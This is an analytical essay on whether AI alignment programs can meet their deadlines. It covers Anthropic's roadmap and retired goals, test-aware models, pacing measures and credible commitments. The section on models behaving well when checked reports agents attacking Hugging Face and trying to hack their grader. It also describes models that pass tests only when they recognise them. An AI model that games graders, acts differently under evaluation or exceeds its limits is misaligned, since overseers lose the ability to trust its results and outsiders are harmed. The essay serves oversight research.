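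The extreme-security project explores how researchers could work on networks cut off from the outside world. Ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so staff could work on the broader security improvements. Anthropic argued that those would do more for safety, and it had come to doubt that isolated networks were practical within one or two years. By October it had listed the controls it needed and built trial versions of its main systems, but it had done little on physical security. The delay looks like a sensible change of priorities, although outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic leaves some details out of the public roadmap to protect its secrets. Its staff and board see the full version.

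### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's Constitution sets out the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow. As part of its alignment goal, Anthropic promised to keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess its models' behaviour systematically, with interpretability as part of the evidence. It also promised to test its arguments thoroughly, for example by checking whether its methods could detect models it had deliberately misaligned.

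In July 2026 Anthropic reworded its promise to update the public document within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic revised the document on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 June, the old wording would require publication by 1 April and the new wording by 30 August. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it can allow a much longer delay.

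On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution current, assessed its models against it and used interpretability in all recent assessments. It had also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. In February, it had been highly confident about the parts of the assessments that didn't involve interpretability, including this testing, and only moderately confident about the parts that did.

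Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking its training data, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. The data may have been fine, or the checks, which looked for problems Claude itself could recognize, may not have been sensitive enough. Anthropic could test the checks by planting bad examples and counting how many they catch.

Anthropic retired the goal to think more about which goals work best for alignment, and promised to publish more about its thinking. It kept the rule about updating the Constitution but did not set a new date for any other alignment work. In the roadmap, Anthropic pledges to try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. Retiring this one doesn't clearly break that pledge, since Anthropic had done most of the work. The planned monitoring inside the company should also help it notice misbehaving models.

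But even the original goal mostly required Anthropic to run checks, not to show that its models had become better aligned. The closest it came to promising a result was a long-term aim, never given a date, that released models should rarely commit obvious, serious violations of the Constitution unless someone deliberately tricks them.

Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. Another concern is that the broad security improvements are not due until July 2027.

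Critics have objected more to the rules around the roadmap than to its goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. One is that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Under the old rule, falling behind on safety could have forced Anthropic to stop. Now, if it misses a roadmap date, it only has to report the miss and can keep building more capable models.

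Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to costly steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for state AI laws. Mowshowitz agreed that these steps had been quite costly, but thought that legitimate outside considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. Anthropic's next roadmap date is 15 December 2026, when it is due to publish a proposal on how governments can help independent evaluators work inside AI companies. A month later, it is due to publish either a second proposal, on how to control the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why it decided against one.

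## Which patterns threaten alignment programs, and which do not carry over

Alignment programs have most of the weaknesses that made earlier programs miss their dates. They also have advantages that the builders of reactors and rockets lacked, mainly because researchers can test an idea quickly and drop it without losing much. The judgements below cover OpenAI and Anthropic and rest on little more than three years of evidence.

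| Pattern | In alignment work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimates of time | Present | OpenAI is very unlikely to meet its July 2027 target |
| Promises shaped by funding or reputation | Unknown | Both companies have a motive, but no hidden longer estimate has come to light |
| A goal set before a method exists | Present | OpenAI admitted in 2023 that nobody there knew how to control superintelligence |
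| Commitment to one approach | Mostly absent | Interpretability teams have changed their methods |
| Substitute milestones | Present | Anthropic's alignment goal required checks, not better-aligned models |
| Self-graded results | Present | Each company decided whether it had met its own goals |
| Reluctance to stop | Absent for alignment projects, present for AI development | OpenAI closed its alignment team after ten months, while both companies kept building stronger models |

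The evidence of low estimates comes from a single case. Anthropic has met most of its target dates, but largely for work it already knew how to do.

Anthropic had an obvious financial motive to overpromise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower AI development, and asked whether the industry should police itself. This motive isn't evidence of deceit, though an internal forecast with a much later date than the public one would be. No such forecast has surfaced.

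Outsiders have begun to check the companies' judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have known that a well-informed outsider disagreed.

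Researchers have several approaches to alignment, but many of their plans depend on AI systems doing much of the work. If nobody can trust those systems to do research, several approaches will be delayed at the same time. The nuclear aircraft program had a similar weakness, since both of its engine designs depended on the shield.

Companies have shown little reluctance to close alignment projects, perhaps too little. They are much more reluctant to stop building the more capable models that alignment is supposed to make safe. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

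### Models that behave well when someone is checking

Unlike a rocket engine, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. Pachocki wrote that future systems must keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. Parnas argued that only a war could realistically test missile defence software. With AI, even a realistic test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test.

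Suppose that a misaligned model misbehaves in 1 percent of situations. If it can't tell tests from real use, the chance that it passes 1,000 independent tests is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

so a clean record would be excellent evidence that the model is not like this. Now suppose that it recognizes 99 percent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only ten tests then reveal anything, and the chance of passing them all is

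0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Running a thousand tests instead of ten helps little if the model can recognize them. Researchers also need to make the tests harder to recognize or suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they suppress it, they have to know that the suppression worked.

Better training doesn't remove the problem, because researchers still have to find out whether it worked. Pachocki described two main methods. One rewards a model for behaving well during training, but the model may not apply the lesson to situations that training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that OpenAI had tried to teach them. The other gives a model examples of good values to generalize from, but enough later training on very hard tasks can weaken the effect, as the model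 learns to bend its principles to reach the goal.

The same incident showed that a model may attack the test itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored their performance.

Watching models in everyday use avoids some of these difficulties, because millions of real tasks produce failures that researchers would not think to test for. But this works only while the failures are small enough to recover from. If a system could do irreversible damage, developers need good evidence that it is safe before they release it, and perhaps before they use it inside the company.

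### When a slip costs safety

NASA flew the Shuttle three years late, and the delay itself put nobody in danger. ITER's delays cost money and postpone results. Alignment research has to succeed before AI becomes capable enough for a misaligned system to do catastrophic harm, and alignment researchers don't control when that happens.

Suppose that a company plans to solve alignment in four years and that dangerous capabilities are five years away. On schedule, it finishes with a year to spare. If the plan slips by half, it takes

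4 × 1.5 = 6 years

and finishes a year too late. For that year, the company either holds back its strongest systems or runs them without knowing how to align them. A slip of just 25 percent would use up the whole margin. The thesis students in Buehler's study took 64 percent longer than their best estimates, and they were doing something thousands of students had done before.

Nobody knows the capability date, so it is better to treat it as a range. If it is equally likely to fall at any time between three and seven years from now, a plan that takes four years has a 25 percent chance of finishing too late. If the plan slips to six years, that chance triples to 75 percent.

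OpenAI's real plan had similar proportions, with a target of July 2027 and superintelligence possible before 2030. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median forecast for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. A half-slip would move OpenAI's target to July 2029, more than a year after that forecast date. Jurkovic's forecast relies heavily on one METR study and could easily be wrong by years. But this date seems to be moving earlier, whereas fusion's dates have tended to move later. Jurkovic quotes a calculation that AI was speeding up research in late 2026 by as much as *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its fast timeline, had predicted for about March 2027.

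Companies may also not notice when they pass the date. METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether the July models had crossed a threshold written to give early warning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### What alignment has in its favour

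Alignment researchers can learn much faster than fusion researchers, who may wait decades for a bigger machine. Anthropic's automated search for ways around its safeguards produced results in a day or two. In his September essay, Amodei argued that experiments have also become more informative. He wrote that studying the weak models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria, whereas current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat. The problem of generalization remains, because lessons from current models may not hold for much more capable systems.

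Unlike a reactor program, an alignment program can drop a failed idea without abandoning a half-built plant. When Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, it could use the same chips for the next experiment. But a company can just as easily take chips away from alignment, and OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to its promised share of computing power.

Alignment research can also be useful when it only partly succeeds. An airplane with half the shielding it needs can't carry a crew, but a method that makes today's models somewhat more reliable helps straight away. Pachocki credits reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique, with a key role in early AI assistants. While building a prototype to prove which model produced an output, Anthropic began digitally signing its models' internal traffic, and the signatures revealed a rare,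 harmless fault. The drawback is that companies can sell a model that is aligned well enough for ordinary work, so the market may not pay for further alignment.

### Does AI speed up alignment as much as capabilities?

The largest potential advantage for alignment programs is that AI systems can do research, although they also speed up work on capabilities. No earlier program had a technology that could help develop itself on this scale.

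The best evidence on capabilities comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing records and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of this acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

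The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment, but there are reasons to expect a smaller one. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Pachocki wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Some alignment work has clear answers, such as finding a prompt that gets past a safeguard, and AI has already beaten people at such work. But researchers have no known answer to check against when they judge whether a model's good behaviour is sincere. OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced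 in August, and wrote that it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep pace.

Alignment is progressing too, and Pachocki thinks that its advances and those in general capability have usually come together. But keeping pace would not be enough for a program that is already behind. Take the plan that has slipped to six years, with dangerous capabilities five years away, and suppose that after one year AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research. The capabilities arrive after

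1 + 4 ÷ 2 = 3 years

and the alignment work finishes after

1 + 5 ÷ 2 = 3.5 years

The gap shrinks from 12 months to 6, but alignment research still finishes after capability research. To finish in time, researchers would have to do five years of alignment work in two, a speedup of 2.5 times, while capability research speeds up 2 times. If alignment research sped up only 1.5 times, the gap would grow to 16 months.

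### Should alignment programs set dates at all?

Dates help large organizations coordinate. Anthropic calls its public goals a "forcing function" because many of them require work from departments with different managers and priorities. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety rules, argues that the earlier rules had this effect. They required strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, once models could help make biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without that requirement, because the work involved so many teams, though he is unsure it deserved so much effort.

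His example supports firm requirements more than it supports deadlines, since the rule was tied to what the models could do. In May 2026, Anthropic decided not to set another dated goal on data retention, because other internal processes already provided enough pressure.

Dates also let outsiders check progress, so anyone can see which goals Anthropic has postponed or retired. Companies that publish no goals avoid this kind of criticism, so it would be perverse to treat Anthropic's visible misses as worse than publishing no goals at all.

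The main objection to deadlines is that they lead people to choose goals they already know how to reach. A manager who must report success by October will prefer "assess every model" to "make models honest". Karnofsky worries that the old rules caused a similar distortion in security, drawing attention to a few prominent measures and away from many small, dull improvements. Very hard requirements didn't work well either. He recalls that staff considering how to protect models against attacks by governments could either try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

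A target date for solving alignment can also make continued scaling look safer than it is. If a company expects to solve alignment in 2027, it can justify training a more powerful model in 2026, but if the date slips, that model will already exist. Anthropic's roadmap is mildly reassuring in the same way, but meeting its goals would not show that more powerful systems were aligned.

On balance, target dates seem worthwhile for work that people know how to do and for experiments with a clear result. A target date for solving alignment as a whole mostly expresses hope, and it does harm if anyone treats it as permission to go faster.

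### Moving the capability date

A company that can't speed up alignment enough could instead slow down capabilities. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The gap in the six-year example is about that long.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a much smaller step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if safety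 and security have not improved enough by January.

Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has modelled several such measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's estimate for the training delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to study waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities.

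| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a one-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days | Under 1% |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days | 10% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 35% |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year | About 100% |

The four estimates are for delays to slightly different points, from dangerous capabilities to superintelligence, and all come from the same small group of forecasters or their model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The order of the measures is more believable than the exact numbers, because delaying one run leaves researchers free to keep improving their methods with the models they already have, while a cap on computing power slows nearly everything they do.

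Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so the delay could hurt Anthropic's business a lot but hardly change when the world reaches dangerous AI.

The pause is also hard to verify. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Those evaluators could settle the question if the company lets them publish their findings.

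Critics want far more than the 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible to make time for an agreement with China, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of aligning superintelligence with high confidence. An earlier plan from the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

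Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. A cap on computing power might provide one more year without a treaty, but no American company or law could sustain a ten-year delay without China's cooperation.

### What a believable promise would contain

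A company's alignment promise with a deadline deserves some trust if outsiders can tell whether the company kept it and the company faces consequences for breaking it. Meeting these two conditions requires four things.

A promise needs a test with a pass mark set in advance, and OpenAI's "research intern" goal had no pass mark. For example, a company might promise that its tools will find at least 80 of 100 flaws hidden in its models, with a limit on false alarms. Using more flaws makes the result more precise. If a tool finds 80 of 100, its true detection rate is probably between roughly 72 and 88 percent, but if it finds 16 of 20, the range is about 62 to 98 percent. The test should also show that the models didn't behave differently because they recognized that they were being tested.

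**An outside grader** should choose the flaws, since a company that plants its own may pick ones its tools can find. The grader should also be free to publish an unfavourable result and the evidence behind it, much of which METR had to leave out. It must also know which model it is judging. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers file a hash with an auditor before a fixed testing period begins. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights, so any later change to the model would show.

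An alignment team could give odds, as Vannevar Bush did for the atomic bomb, and attach them to a range of dates. It might say it has a 50 percent chance of passing the test by the end of 2028 and a 90 percent chance by 2032. Past projects can suggest how wide the range should be, although no good reference class exists for alignment. The company should also publish a range for when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If the two ranges overlap heavily, everyone can see the risk years before the deadline.

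A company that misses an alignment goal loses little by reporting the miss, as Anthropic's rules require. A useful penalty would slow capability research, because cutting the alignment team's budget would make the problem worse. The strictest version would forbid training a more capable model until the current one meets the goal. Companies reasonably object that a rival could then overtake them, and they will probably rewrite a promise that becomes ruinous to keep. A milder rule could move a fixed share of computing power from capabilities to alignment for every month of delay. Anthropic's promise to extend its training delay is the right kind of penalty, but the company has published no test for what would be good enough in January, and it will judge the result itself.
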